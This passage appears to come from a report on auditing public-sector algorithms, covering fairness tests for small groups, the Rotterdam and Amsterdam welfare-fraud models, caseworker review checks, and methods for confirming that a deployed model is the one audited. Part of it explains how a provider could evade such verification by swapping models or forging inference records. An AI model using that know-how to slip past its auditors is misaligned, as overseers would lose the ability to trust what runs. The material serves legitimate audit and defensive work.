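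Some groups are too small for these tests. A minority might have 400 honest claimants in the files, compared with 8,000 others. Even if the model flagged exactly 8% of both groups, the 90% interval for the difference would extend 2.3 points either side of zero, and the claim would fail the equivalence test. An ordinary test for a gap is not much use either. If the model wrongly flags 8% of the others, the minority's true rate has to be around 12% for the auditor to have an 80% chance of detecting the gap.

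Small subgroups are common. In *KAISEN* (2026), a benchmark of models that predict medical risk, the median subgroup had 308 patients and the smallest, Black patients without insurance, had 30. No subgroup was large enough for the study's reference test. When a group has only a handful of people, even the largest possible disparity may not count as proof. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025) offers a way to calculate how extreme the outcomes would have to be to count as proof at each group size.

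*Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) recommends treating a group like the 400 as unresolved, and publishing its size, the raw disparity, the confidence interval and the smallest gap the test could have detected. That seems right, and it is better than leaving the group out of the report, which readers may take as a pass. The agency can then collect more years of claims or combine the group with similar ones, though combining can hide a bad result for one small group in a larger average.

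The auditor can also examine which fields the model uses and how they relate to membership of the group. One way to test a field is to run each of the 400 claims twice, changing only that field. Each claim is compared with an altered copy of itself, so chance differences between people don't affect the result. If changing "country of birth" raises 60 scores and lowers none, the auditor has found a real effect with only 400 claims. But the method misses effects that work through other fields, such as a postcode where most of the minority live.

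Testing many small groups makes false alarms more likely. An auditor who tests 20 groups at the 5% level has about a 64% chance of at least one false alarm if the model treats them all alike and the tests are independent. The auditor should name the groups beforehand and, if any other group shows an unexpected result, test that result again on new claims.

### Who was honest, and who belongs to which group

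The agency knows whether a claim was fraudulent only if someone investigated it. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem, and a larger sample does not solve it.

Uneven past investigation can make a fair model look unfair. In a hypothetical example, 2,000 native-born and 2,000 foreign-born claimants each include 200 fraudsters, and the model flags 5% of the honest people and 60% of the fraudsters in both groups. Past investigators caught all 200 foreign-born fraudsters but only 100 of the native-born ones, because they checked foreign-born claimants more closely. The files therefore list 100 native-born fraudsters as honest. The model correctly flags 60 of them, but the auditor counts those flags as wrongful, along with the 90 that really are. The native-born rate of wrongful flags comes out as 150 of 1,900, or 7.9%, when the true rate is 5%. The same error would make a model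 look fair if it wrongly flagged 7.9% of honest foreign-born people and 5% of honest native-born people.

Excluding people who were never investigated doesn't help much. The honest people who remain looked suspicious enough to investigate, so the model probably flags them more often than other honest people.

The best remedy is to investigate a random sample, but this is expensive and burdens the people in it. If about 21% of claimants have broken a rule, as in one random sample from Rotterdam, finding 3,200 honest people in each group takes about 4,050 investigations per group. A cheaper version is for experienced staff to re-read a random set of old files without contacting anyone or knowing what the model or the first investigator concluded. They will miss fraud that leaves no trace in the file, but they will look equally hard at everyone.

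The agency may also not record the characteristic that matters. It probably records country of birth, but perhaps not ethnicity or disability. An auditor can use a proxy, such as language, but this makes the comparison less accurate. If a fifth of the people in each of two language groups belong in the other, a true gap of 2.5 points shrinks to 1.5, and the model passes a test it should fail. Finding a gap with a rough proxy is therefore more informative than finding none.

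### Rotterdam's welfare-fraud model

Rotterdam pays welfare benefits to about 30,000 people. From 2017 it used a machine-learning model, built with the consulting firm Accenture, to choose whom to investigate. The model took in 315 pieces of information, including age, gender, language skills and caseworkers' opinions, and gave each person a score between 0 and 1. The city investigated, on average, about 1,000 of the people with the highest scores each year.

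The investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports spent nearly two years getting access. The city eventually handed over the source code, the list of variables, the trained model and its own performance reports. It refused to release the training data and sent charts instead, but it had accidentally left the data's rows in the web file behind the charts. After taking legal and privacy advice, the journalists kept the rows for their analysis. The rows did not show who had broken the rules, so the journalists could calculate how often the model flagged each group but not how often it wrongly flagged honest people. They had white-box access as the previous section defines it, but still could not test a claim like the invented agency's.

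They compared groups first by scoring the real data, then by scoring two copies of it that differed in a single characteristic, such as one with everyone set to male and one with everyone set to female. In the real data, women's average scores were only 0.01 higher than men's. When only gender changed, the difference grew to almost 0.02, because other characteristics had been hiding part of the effect. Women in this second test were 1.25 times as likely as men to be in the high-risk group. People with poor Dutch were 2.2 times as likely to be in that group as people with good Dutch. An invented migrant mother was more than five times as likely as a single Dutch man to be flagged.

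Some of this may have come from the training data. It covered 12,707 people who had all been investigated before, and investigators had found violations in about half the cases, compared with 21% in the random sample. The city had investigated some of them because of anonymous tips and others because it was checking one type of person that year. Only 52 were under 27, though it would have taken about 880 to match the city's welfare population, according to *Inside the Suspicion Machine* (2023), an article by Lighthouse Reports and WIRED that the Pulitzer Center reprinted. Yet age affected the scores more than anything else, and young people scored highest.

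Rotterdam's code included a test for bias that nobody had run. The city's director of income said that staff had run similar tests and found that the model over-selected some groups. The city removed several variables but kept using the model until late 2021, when it suspended its use after a critical outside review. It then tried to build a better model but gave up because it could not rule out bias, according to *Re-examining benefit recipients*, the city's entry in the Algorithm Register, the Dutch government's public list of algorithms. The city now picks people at random or investigates a particular topic, according to a City of Rotterdam leaflet for residents.

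In the same register entry, the city writes that the algorithm does not process information such as age. Anyone with the model file could see that the version used in 2020 and 2021 did, but an auditor with only the entry would have had no reason to doubt the city's claim.

### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam set out to avoid Rotterdam's mistakes. Its model, Smart Check, screened new welfare applications and selected which ones to investigate. It used 15 pieces of information, none of them gender, nationality or age, and people could trace its scores back to individual inputs. The city trained it on 3,400 past investigations. Before using it on anyone, the city tested it for bias, carried out a human rights assessment and consulted outside experts.

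The city also consulted the Participation Council, a committee of benefit recipients and their advocates, and dropped some variables, including age, at the council's urging. The council still wanted the project stopped, arguing that screening everyone was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent.

Lighthouse Reports asked for the documents in early 2023 and got the code and several versions of the model almost at once. Data protection law prevented the city from sharing the applicants' records, so the journalists wrote tests, city staff ran them on the real data, and the city returned only totals. Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* describes this arrangement as the first of its kind to the organisation's knowledge. The totals covered eight characteristics, three sets of data, and the model before and after the city tried to correct it.

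This arrangement could suit the invented agency well, but it requires trust, because the city could have made up the totals. The journalists saw no sign of that, but when the city repeated parts of its analysis, it could not fully reproduce its earlier results, and rounding did not explain the differences. An auditor using this method should at least watch the staff run the code and ask for a few results that someone can check by hand.

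### Four measures of the same model

The results for the original model depend heavily on the choice of measure. The figures come from Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*. "Wrongly" here means the application did not deserve an investigation.

| Measure | What it counts | Dutch | Non-Dutch | Who is worse off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical parity | Flagged people, as a share of the whole group | 34.6% | 53.0% | Non-Dutch |
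| False positive share | Wrongly flagged people, as a share of the whole group | 13.7% | 17.7% | Non-Dutch |
| Wrongful-flag rate | Wrongly flagged people, as a share of those who did nothing wrong | 25.9% | 43.9% | Non-Dutch |
| False discovery rate | Wrongly flagged people, as a share of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% | Dutch |

The city chose to equalise the false positive share, because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. On that measure the gap was 4 points. On the wrongful-flag rate it was 18. The two are connected by a simple formula:

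false positive share = wrongful-flag rate × share of the group who did nothing wrong

In these data, about 53% of the Dutch applicants and 40% of the non-Dutch applicants had done nothing wrong. If the city had brought both groups' false positive shares to 13.7%, an honest non-Dutch applicant would still have faced a 34% chance of being wrongly flagged, against 26% for an honest Dutch applicant. The 40% figure comes from investigators' judgements. If they had been too quick to find fault with non-Dutch applicants, this remaining inequality would have looked smaller than it was.

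The measures can also conflict. Suppose 5% of native-born and 10% of foreign-born claimants at the invented agency commit fraud, and a model flags 5% of honest people and 60% of fraudsters in both groups. Among 10,000 native-born claimants it makes 475 wrongful flags and 300 correct ones, so 61% of its flags are wrong. Among 10,000 foreign-born claimants it makes 450 wrongful flags and 600 correct ones, so 43% are wrong. The false discovery rates differ even though the wrongful-flag rates are equal. When groups differ in how often they commit fraud, no model that makes mistakes can flag equal shares of honest people, catch equal shares of fraudsters and also have equal false discovery rates. In Amsterdam, reducing the gap on one measure did increase it on another. Lighthouse Reports writes that this always happens, which is too strong, since a more accurate model can reduce several gaps at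 once.

When an agency writes that its model is "fair", or that "rates" differ by less than 2 points, the auditor should find out when and why the agency chose its measure, and then calculate the others. For a fraud screen, the strongest case is for the wrongful-flag rate, because it describes the risk to a person who has done nothing wrong. The false discovery rate matters more to caseworkers, who need to know how far to trust a flag. An agency that chose its measure after seeing all four results deserves much less credit for passing.

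### What changed in the pilot

The city first tested Smart Check on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Experts re-investigated those the model flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. People without Dutch citizenship were about 30% more likely to be wrongly flagged than Dutch citizens, and people with a non-Western nationality almost twice as likely as those with a Western one. The model was also 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women, according to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), a reprint of an article by Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper Trouw.

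The city had also checked its caseworkers for bias, which agencies rarely do. The caseworkers had the opposite bias, more often wrongly flagging women and Dutch nationals.

To correct the model, the city changed the weight of past cases in training. Among non-Western applicants, it gave less weight to cases that deserved an investigation and more to cases that did not. It did the reverse for Western applicants. The gap between the nationality groups almost disappeared. In *Researchworthiness*, its entry in the Algorithm Register, the city wrote that the model treated groups more equally than its existing process did on almost all sensitive characteristics. An external auditor who repeated the tests at that point might well have confirmed the city's claim.

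Then the city used the model on nearly 1,600 live applications in 2023. This time the model was more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants and women, women by 22%. It also flagged more people than caseworkers had, though its purpose was to flag fewer, and was no better at finding applications that deserved an investigation. The responsible alderman, Rutger Groot Wassink, stopped the pilot in November 2023. The project had cost roughly €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consultancy Deloitte. Amsterdam went back to its caseworkers, whose bias it had measured but not corrected, and has repeatedly postponed a promised report on the subject.

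Nobody has fully explained the reversal. Lighthouse Reports thinks the threshold for a flag was too low, because more than half of the training cases deserved an investigation and far fewer real applications do. That would explain the excess of flags but not which groups received them. The 2023 applicants may have differed from those in 2021, and a correction fitted to one group of people may not work for another.

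Chance may have contributed too. If 800 men and 800 women applied, and the city wrongly flagged 15% of the men and 18.3% of the women, the 95% interval for the gap would run from slightly below zero to about 7 points. These numbers are assumed, but they show that 1,600 applications can be too few to distinguish a gap of this size from chance. The published accounts also differ on whether caseworkers kept screening the same applications during the pilot. If they did, the city could have compared their decisions with the model's. Lighthouse Reports writes that the model fully replaced them, which would have made that comparison impossible.

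Amsterdam was careful and open, but its test on past cases did not predict how the model would treat new applicants. No test before launch can rule this out. Groves (2024), in *Code & conduct*, a report for the Ada Lovelace Institute, warns that a system can pass in the laboratory and discriminate in use, and recommends repeated audits. For the invented agency, the auditor should state which months the claims used in the test came from and check whether the result holds in each year separately. If the gap moves between 0.5 and 3 points from year to year, the agency has a poor basis for promising a gap of less than 2 points. The auditor can also recommend a pilot in which a flag has no effect on anyone's payments.

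Even a thorough test covers only the groups somebody thought to examine. Lighthouse Reports found that Smart Check wrongly flagged parents more often than other people, and that the correction for nationality had made this worse. The city confirmed that it had not looked at whether applicants had children.

### Testing whether caseworkers really review the flags

The agency also claims that a caseworker reviews every flag. Amsterdam similarly promised that one enforcement employee would check each flag, a second would investigate, and a third would decide. The city trained its staff and wrote instructions against trusting the model too much. Those are sensible steps, but training people doesn't show that they disagree with the model when it is wrong.

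One indicator is the override rate, the share of flags that caseworkers reject. To interpret it, the auditor needs to estimate what it should be. Suppose 38,000 of the agency's 40,000 yearly claims are honest, and a fifth of those come from foreign-born people. If the system wrongly flags 5% of honest claims from native-born people and 6.5% of those from foreign-born people, it produces about 2,000 wrongful flags. With 2,400 flags in total, careful caseworkers should reject about five in six. An override rate of 10% would mean that most wrongly flagged people are investigated. The caseworkers may not be at fault, because the files may not contain enough information to clear anyone.

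The auditor should also calculate the override rate for each group. If caseworkers catch 85% of the wrongful flags on native-born claimants but only 70% of those on foreign-born claimants, then 0.75% of honest native-born claimants and 1.95% of honest foreign-born claimants remain under suspicion after the review. The gap narrows to 1.2 percentage points, but honest foreign-born claimants are now 2.6 times as likely to remain under suspicion, up from 1.3 times as likely to be flagged by the model alone.

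Time per case is easy to measure if the software logs when a caseworker opens and closes a file. A long time is weak evidence of careful review, because the caseworker may have left the file open over lunch. One such file can also raise the average enough to hide twenty that the caseworker closed in ten seconds. It is better to count the decisions that took less time than reading the claim would, since these are hard to explain, and to check whether the caseworker opened the attached documents.

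Seeded cases are the most direct test. The auditor takes old claims whose correct outcome is well established, changes the names, adds a flag and puts them in the caseworkers' queue. The test should include both honest and fraudulent claims, because a caseworker who dismissed every flag would get a perfect score on honest claims alone. If the test includes 60 honest claims and caseworkers correctly clear them all, their true error rate on honest claims could still be almost 5%.

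The auditor can also measure how much the flag itself sways caseworkers by flagging a random half of the honest claims. If a caseworker finds grounds for suspicion in 12 of 30 flagged files but only 4 of 30 similar files without a flag, much of the suspicion comes from the flag. Managers should tell staff that these tests happen, but not when, and the auditor must remove the planted claims before anyone acts on them.

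Before launch there is no live queue, so the auditor has to run these tests as an exercise, with the actual staff and at the planned pace of 12 minutes a flag. Staff are likely to be more careful when they know it is an exercise, so a failure is strong evidence against the agency's claim. If they pass, the auditor should run a second test a few months after launch.

### What happens to people after a flag

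A wrongful-flag rate counts every flag the same, but the investigations that follow can differ greatly. One may involve only a check of a bank statement. In one Rotterdam case, investigators went through a mother's laundry, counted the toothbrushes and asked intimate questions in front of her children. An official review later upheld her complaint. In Amsterdam, investigators could visit some people's homes unannounced, and an investigation could delay money that the applicant needed. If foreign-born people get home visits and native-born people get letters, equal wrongful-flag rates hide a large difference in treatment. The auditor can use the case files to count visits, letters and weeks of delay separately for each group.

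Appeals need the same attention. A small number of complaints may mean that people are content, or that they are afraid to complain or don't know they can. The auditor learns more by starting with the people whom the agency eventually cleared, and checking how many had lost money in the meantime, how long they waited to get it back, and whether they had to ask for it. Before launch, the auditor can look for this information in the files of the process that the model will replace.

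Files contain what officials chose to record, so the auditor also has to talk to the people affected. The Pulitzer Center's *This Algorithm Could Ruin Your Life* (2023) opens with Imane, a mother of three in Rotterdam who was still in pain from abdominal surgery when two investigators questioned her in a small cubicle. She risked losing the money she used for rent. The agency's data might show only that an interview was completed.

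Interviews can improve the statistical tests too. The Rotterdam model had 315 variables, too many for the journalists to test every combination, so they used more than a dozen interviews to decide which combinations of characteristics to run through it. One of the resulting profiles, a struggling single mother, received one of the highest scores.

A dozen interviews can't show how common an experience is, and people who come forward have often had the worst experiences. The auditor should therefore draw some names at random from everyone flagged in a pilot or under the old process, including people who never complained. People are more likely to talk if the agency won't learn who said what. If three of twenty interviewees mention an unannounced visit, the auditor can use the case files to count how often investigators made such visits, and to whom.

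## Confirming that the system tested is the system in use

An impact assessment describes one version of a system, and the auditor usually tests a copy of that version. By the time the public deals with the system, someone may have changed the threshold for flagging a case, connected a new data source or installed the vendor's latest model. The audit report will not show these changes.

British police forces search a national database of more than 19 million custody photographs for faces that resemble a suspect's. Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that police chiefs learned in September 2024 that the system suggested wrong matches more often for women, Black people and people aged 40 and under. The National Police Chiefs' Council ordered a higher threshold for a match, which greatly reduced the bias but cut the share of searches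 with a potential match from 56% to 14%. It reversed the order a month later because forces complained that they were getting fewer leads. The Home Office and the council have refused to say which threshold forces now use, so an outsider with all the test results still can't tell which of them apply.

The live facial recognition system that police use can also differ from the one tested. Computer Weekly reports that the National Physical Laboratory found no statistically significant difference between demographic groups in software used by two police forces at a threshold of 0.6. MCTD, a research centre in Cambridge, points out that London's Metropolitan Police had used 0.55 in ten trial deployments from 2016 to 2019. Judging by the laboratory's results, the software would have performed worse for Black people than for white people at that setting. Those trials may also have used an older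 version of the software, in which case the laboratory's results might not apply to them at any threshold.

### What counts as the same system

For a given claim in a rights assessment, two versions count as the same system if no difference between them could reasonably be expected to change whether the claim is true. The system includes everything between the claimant's form and the consequences for the claimant, such as the data, model, threshold and staff instructions.

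The definition is hard to apply because the auditor may have to test a difference to learn whether it matters. The auditor can instead list the parts of the system that each claim depends on. If any of those parts changes, the auditor treats the system as a different one until someone shows that the claim still holds.

Changing a threshold can make the system in use different from the system tested, even if the model file stays identical. When the invented benefits agency lowers its threshold from 80 to 75, the gap in wrongful-flag rates grows from 1.5 to 3.5 points, so a test run at 80 no longer supports the claim that the gap is under 2 points.

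Retraining changes the model file but may leave the assessment accurate. If the vendor retrains the model on last year's cases, it may still flag 6% of claims, but those claims may come from different people. The auditor can't tell whether the assessment is still accurate without repeating the test.

A change to caseworkers' instructions is a harder case. Suppose caseworkers used to phone claimants before deciding, and the agency now tells them to refer every flag that the file alone doesn't clear. The model's wrongful-flag rates stay the same, but if caseworkers used to clear 85% of about 2,000 wrongful flags a year and now clear 40%, the number of honest people investigated rises from 300 to 1,200. The claim that "a caseworker reviews every flag" is still literally true. The definition therefore has to use what readers would reasonably take a claim to mean, or it would miss this fourfold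 increase in harm.

### Change logs and fingerprints

Change logs are the easiest evidence to obtain. Version-control software stores each change to the code with its author and date, and a deployment log records which version ran when. The auditor reads both for the period since the test and asks about every entry that affects a listed part.

A change log contains only the changes that people record, and a vendor that hosts the model can update it without telling the agency. Even a recorded change can have effects that nobody intended or noticed. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) describes a fault in Anthropic's service that kept its language models from choosing the most likely next token, or fragment of text. The fault went undetected for weeks, and some people who wrote in English got Thai or Chinese characters back. Nobody had decided to change the model, so even an accurate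 change log would not have shown the fault.

A cryptographic commitment is harder to evade. Before the audit, the vendor computes the hash of the model file and publishes it with a date. The hash doesn't disclose the model, but the vendor can't feasibly produce a different file with the same hash. The auditor checks that the test copy has the published hash. Months later, an engineer computes the hash of the file on the live server while the auditor watches. A match means the two files are identical.

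The agency should commit to more than the model, because the threshold and the code that prepares the inputs are often in separate files. It can also hash the caseworkers' manual. Before hashing something as small as a threshold, the agency has to add a long random number, because otherwise anyone could hash every value from 0 to 100 and see which one matches.

Saving the same model in another format changes its hash, so a mismatch doesn't prove that the model behaves differently. Even if the hashes match, the vendor could leave the committed model on the server's disk and run another one.

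### Replaying logged decisions

The auditor can check what the live system did by replaying its decisions. The agency logs the input, score and outcome for every claim. The auditor draws 300 decisions at random from the agency's payment system, runs the same inputs through the audited copy and compares the results.

If all 300 randomly chosen cases match, the auditor can say with 95% confidence that the true mismatch rate is below about 1%. If the true rate were *p*, the chance of finding no mismatches would be (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰, which is about 4.9% when *p* is 1% and smaller when *p* is higher. The statistical rule of three approximates this upper limit as 3 ÷ *n* for *n* random cases with no mismatches. A single mismatch in 300 would raise the limit to about 1.6%.

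One per cent of the agency's 40,000 decisions a year is 400 decisions. If all 400 were extra flags on the 7,600 honest foreign-born claimants, that group's wrongful-flag rate would rise by more than 5 points and the agency's claim would be badly wrong. The auditor therefore needs a separate sample from that group. The measured gap of 1.5 points leaves room for a rise of only half a point. Ruling out a rise of that size takes about 600 matching decisions on honest foreign-born claimants, assuming the native-born rate has not fallen.

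Replaying 300 decisions would probably catch the change of threshold from 80 to 75. That change affects about 1.3% of claims, so the sample has a 98% chance of including at least one. The replay would probably miss an update that added the rule about foreign bank accounts, because the rule affects three claims in 10,000 and the sample has only about a 9% chance of including one.

A replayed decision can differ from the original even when the system is the same. If a claimant corrects their income after the decision and the agency overwrites the old figure, the replay will use an input that the model never received. The log therefore has to preserve each input as it was at the time of the decision. Before launch there are no live decisions to replay, so the auditor has to use decisions from a pilot or make the finding conditional on a replay in the first month after launch.

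### When exact replay fails

A table of points gives the same score every time, but if the vendor adds a large language model to read claimants' letters, the model may give different outputs for the same letter. Computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of the additions slightly affects the result. On a shared server, that order can depend on how many other requests arrive at once. Karvonen and colleagues cite an experiment in which a large model produced 80 different outputs in 1,000 runs on the same input, even though it always chose the most likely token.

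An operator can avoid most variation between repeated runs by controlling the conditions. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) notes that a local model replays exactly if it handles one request at a time with a fixed random seed. In *EigenAI* (2026), 10,000 test runs on two machines with the same type of graphics processor (GPU) matched to the last bit, while a different type of GPU gave slightly different numbers.

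In Karvonen and colleagues' method for ordinary services, the provider and the auditor share the random seed. The auditor runs the logged text through a trusted copy of the model and measures how far each token is from the one the copy would have chosen. When the provider is honest, more than 98% of tokens match exactly. With 300 tokens, the method almost perfectly separated the reference model from a version with its weights compressed to 4 bits, a common way of saving money. It was less sensitive when the auditor and the provider used different hardware.

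In another approach, *TOPLOC*, the provider stores a compact record of the model's activations, 258 bytes for every 32 tokens, which can be checked later by rerunning the model. In its own tests, the method detected every change of model, prompt or numerical precision. Karvonen and colleagues object that it misses smaller changes, such as some compression of the weights. They also point out that a provider could write any text and then compute a valid record from it. A valid record therefore shows that the text and the activations are consistent, but not that the model generated the text.

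### Do two services run the same model?

If the vendor won't supply the live file or a usable log, the auditor can send the same requests to the audited copy and to the live service. If the model always gives the same score for the same input, any difference is a finding. A language model can answer the same request differently each time, so the auditor needs a statistical test. The test in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) assumes that the model hasn't changed since the first measurement, and the auditor rejects that assumption only if the answers differ by more than chance would explain. As with tests for a fairness gap, failing to find a difference doesn't prove that there is none.

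Some services also return the probabilities of the most likely next tokens. For these services, the test in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) needs only one token of output per request. It repeats the request several times and compares the average probabilities.

*API-TAIL* (2026) examines only the text of a provider's answers to detect whether a fraction of requests went to a cheaper model. The auditor needs the advertised model's weights to calculate how surprising each answer would be if that model had written it. Honest providers use different settings, which tend to make the whole batch more or less surprising, so the method first adjusts for that shift. It then counts the answers that are still very surprising and compares that count with the number that honest providers' settings produce.

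With 200 requests, the method wrongly flagged each of 26 services that had made no swap at most 7% of the time. When a tenth of the answers came from another model, it detected the swap at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings. In one of the other three, the substitute was the previous release of the same model, served by the developer itself and answering as it would for an ordinary user. The method never detected this swap when it affected a tenth of the answers, and detected it only 7% of the time when it affected a quarter. This case matters most to the agency because an ordinary vendor update may look much like it.

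Differences in software can also cause false alarms. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) found that an older test could show large differences between unaltered copies of the same model and rarely detected when a provider had compressed a small model. All these tests assume that the service treats everyone alike, but a developer could give auditors different answers from the ones the public gets.

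### Proofs that a particular model gave the answer

A provider can use a zero-knowledge proof to show that an answer came from a specific model without revealing the weights. The provider publishes a cryptographic commitment to the model, then computes a proof for each answer from the steps of the calculation. Anyone with the commitment, the request and the answer can check the proof, and a provider that used other weights has practically no chance of passing.

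Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (November 2026) introduced FlashProve, a prototype provable inference system. Pogorelec (2026) notes in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* that without such a system, outside evaluators can't confirm that the model they tested is the one the provider serves.

Solberg (2026), in *Sable*, presents a competing system and points out that FlashProve by default proves only one token per proof. Sable covers the whole reply, but its proofs are not zero-knowledge. About 20,000 proofs, or half a year of claims at the agency, would reveal a vendor's secret weights. Solberg therefore recommends Sable for models whose weights are already public.

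Both systems require the provider to convert the model to whole-number arithmetic, which changes it slightly. Solberg's converted version of a 32-billion-parameter model chose the same next token as the original at 86.3% of positions. The auditor therefore has to test the converted model if that is the one the agency runs. Otherwise, even a flawless proof for every answer would be about a model that nobody audited.

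Song (2026), in *FlashProve-Next*, avoids the conversion by checking random samples of the original calculation, which gives a weaker guarantee. At the default settings, a provider could skip just under half of the computation in every answer and still pass, though checking more samples lowers this limit. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) also proves only part of the calculation. On a 7-billion-parameter model, committing to the calculation took about 6 milliseconds and checking the proof took about 12, while an older full proof took 388 seconds to produce.

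For a retrained model, the agency might also want evidence of how the vendor trained it. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) describes a proof of training. In benchmarks with synthetic inputs, the proof took 41 to 59 seconds to produce and under half a second to check, once the vendor had committed to the weights.

### Secure hardware

Some processors can run a program in an isolated area that even the machine's owner can't read or alter. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) explains how an outsider can check what runs there. The chip computes a hash, called a measurement, of the code and configuration loaded at the start. The outsider sends the chip a fresh random number, and the chip returns a report containing the measurement and that number, signed with a key that traces to the manufacturer. The random number prevents the operator from reusing an old report.

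*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) uses statements signed by hardware to link an audit to later use of the model. The auditor loads the test and the provider loads the model, and neither sees the other's material. The hardware signs a statement that ties the hashes of the model, test code and test data to the result. The public service later runs on similar hardware, which loads only a model with the same hash and signs each answer.

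This approach probably comes closest to what the agency needs, because it covers both the audit and everyday use. But everyone has to trust the hardware maker, which in this prototype was also the cloud company, Amazon. Researchers have broken into such isolated areas before. The signature also covers only what the operator loaded into the isolated area, so a threshold applied afterwards on another server could change unnoticed.

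The table gives the size of model and the cost for each of the main implementations.

| Method | Implementation | Size of model | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replay with a shared seed | Karvonen and colleagues | 8 and 30 billion parameters | Nothing extra for the provider; the auditor has to run the text through the model again |
| Statistical test on text | *API-TAIL* | 27 and 31 billion | Under $0.16 and two to eight minutes on one GPU for 200 requests |
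| Zero-knowledge proof | FlashProve, as reported by Pogorelec | 400 billion, of which about 17 billion are active per token | About 72 to 94 times the GPU cost of ordinary use; 17 seconds to check a proof |
| Full proof that is not zero-knowledge | Solberg | 32 billion | 92.5 seconds and 6.4 cents for 4,096 tokens |
| Zero-knowledge proof of random samples | Song | 0.6 billion | About 450 seconds on a GPU for one proof |
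| Secure hardware | Schnabl and colleagues | 8 billion, compressed to 4 bits | $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, against $0.12 on an ordinary GPU |

Schnabl and colleagues expect secure GPUs to reduce their method's overhead to about five times the normal cost. For the agency's present fraud screen, hashes and a replay would provide most of the assurance needed for very little money. The newer methods are worthwhile if the vendor hosts the model, keeps it secret and has a reason to swap it.

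### What a perfect match leaves open

None of these methods shows that the test data resemble the people affected. In the vendor's test, half of the honest foreign-born claimants were tenants and half were homeowners, and the model flagged 11% of the tenants and 2% of the homeowners. If tenants make up 70% of next year's honest foreign-born claimants, the group's wrongful-flag rate rises from 6.5% to 8.3%. If the native-born rate stays at 5%, the gap grows to 3.3 points. Every hash would still match and every proof would still pass, because the model would be the same.

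The process around the model can change just as invisibly. The agency might begin to stop payments on the day the model flags a case, extend the screening to renewals or move half of its caseworkers to another office. An auditor learns about such changes from staff, case files and claimants.

### When an audit finding should lapse

Brundage and colleagues argue that an audit finding should state the conditions it depends on, such as the model version, the safety settings and how the company deploys the system. When an important condition no longer holds, the finding should lapse automatically or go back for review. They compare this to aviation, where an organisation must seek an amendment to its approval if changes mean it no longer meets the requirements. They also want companies to warn auditors of planned changes.

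This would improve on Article 27, which leaves it to the deployer to decide whether anything has changed. If the auditor and the agency write down the conditions in advance, the agency has less room to decide afterwards that an inconvenient change was trivial. The finding that the gap is under 2 points might lapse when:

- the hash of the model, the settings or the input code changes
- the agency uses the model on a new kind of claim
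- the share of claims that the model flags in a month leaves the range of 5% to 7%
- twelve months have passed since the test

The monthly check can reveal a change that nobody reported. With about 3,300 claims a month and a normal rate of 6%, the share flagged would fall outside that range by chance only about once in five years. Lowering the threshold to 75 would raise the rate to at least 7.3%, which would put the share outside the range in most months. The check would not detect a change that flags different people but the same number of them, so it can't replace the hashes.

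The finding on caseworkers depends on other conditions, such as the wording of their instructions and the time they have for each flag. Brundage and colleagues suggest checking slow-moving matters like governance once or twice a year, reviewing releases and incidents as they happen, and monitoring settings continuously. A finding that managers had a launch rule on a certain date doesn't expire, though new evidence could overturn it.

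If the conditions are so strict that every update voids the audit, the agency may put off fixing a known fault, such as a bug that flags parents too often, to keep its finding. Brundage and colleagues warn auditors against overreacting to changes, but they concede that there is no agreement on how large a change should trigger a new certification. One sensible compromise is to suspend the finding when the model changes, repeat the original test on the stored cases and some recent ones, and restore the finding if the claim still holds. For a small fraud screen, this might take a few days. The auditor would start again only if the test failed or the change affected something the test didn't cover.

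Readers also need to know when a finding no longer applies. The British police council could have said publicly that its statement that bias had fallen applied only at the higher threshold. Anyone who learned of the reversal a month later would then have known that the statement no longer held.

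## Internal release gates: what outsiders can and cannot verify

The invented agency's third claim is that its own rules barred the launch unless the gap in wrongful-flag rates was under 2 percentage points. Such a rule is a release gate, an internal decision point that a system can pass only if it meets stated conditions. An auditor can confirm much about a gate from dated documents, but it is much harder to find out whether the managers would have obeyed the rule if the gap had been 3 points and they had already paid the vendor.

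### The parts of a gate

A gate has six parts. The table compares the agency's gate with the one in M-25-21, the US Office of Management and Budget (OMB) memorandum that set a deadline of 3 April 2026 for federal agencies.

| Part | The invented agency | US federal agencies |
|---|---|---|
| Scope rule: which systems have to pass | Every model that screens claims | AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect rights or safety |
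| Evidence: what the decision rests on | The vendor's test report and the FRIA | Tests, an impact assessment, plans for monitoring and appeals, and other practices |
| Threshold: what counts as passing | A gap under 2 points | Completion of every practice, with no limit on error rates |
| Decision-maker | The head of the agency | The official who accepts the risk, or the chief AI officer for a waiver |
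| Power to stop | The head can refuse or postpone the launch | The agency must discontinue a use that doesn't comply |
| Record | Minutes and a signed approval | An entry in the agency's public AI inventory, and a summary of any waiver |

An outsider with access to the documents can usually establish that the gate existed, what its threshold was, when it was written down, who signed the approval, and whether the tests came before the launch. The best evidence is a copy that the project team doesn't control. If the agency put the 2-point limit in its call for tenders, every bidder has a dated copy, so a manager would gain nothing by backdating the rule.

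Sometimes public records are enough to check the order of events. Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), part of the US Department of Homeland Security, uses an app called Mobile Fortify to identify people from their faces and fingerprints. According to FedScoop's *ICE drives AI use case growth within Homeland Security* (2026), the department's January 2026 inventory gave May 2025 as the start of use and listed the impact assessment as unfinished. Outsiders could therefore see that ICE had used the app for about eight months without a finished assessment. This didn't necessarily break the rules, because the deadline was still two months away.

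A signature identifies who signed the form, but it doesn't prove that the signer could still have stopped the release. They may have received the form after a minister had announced the launch date.

### The deadline of 3 April 2026

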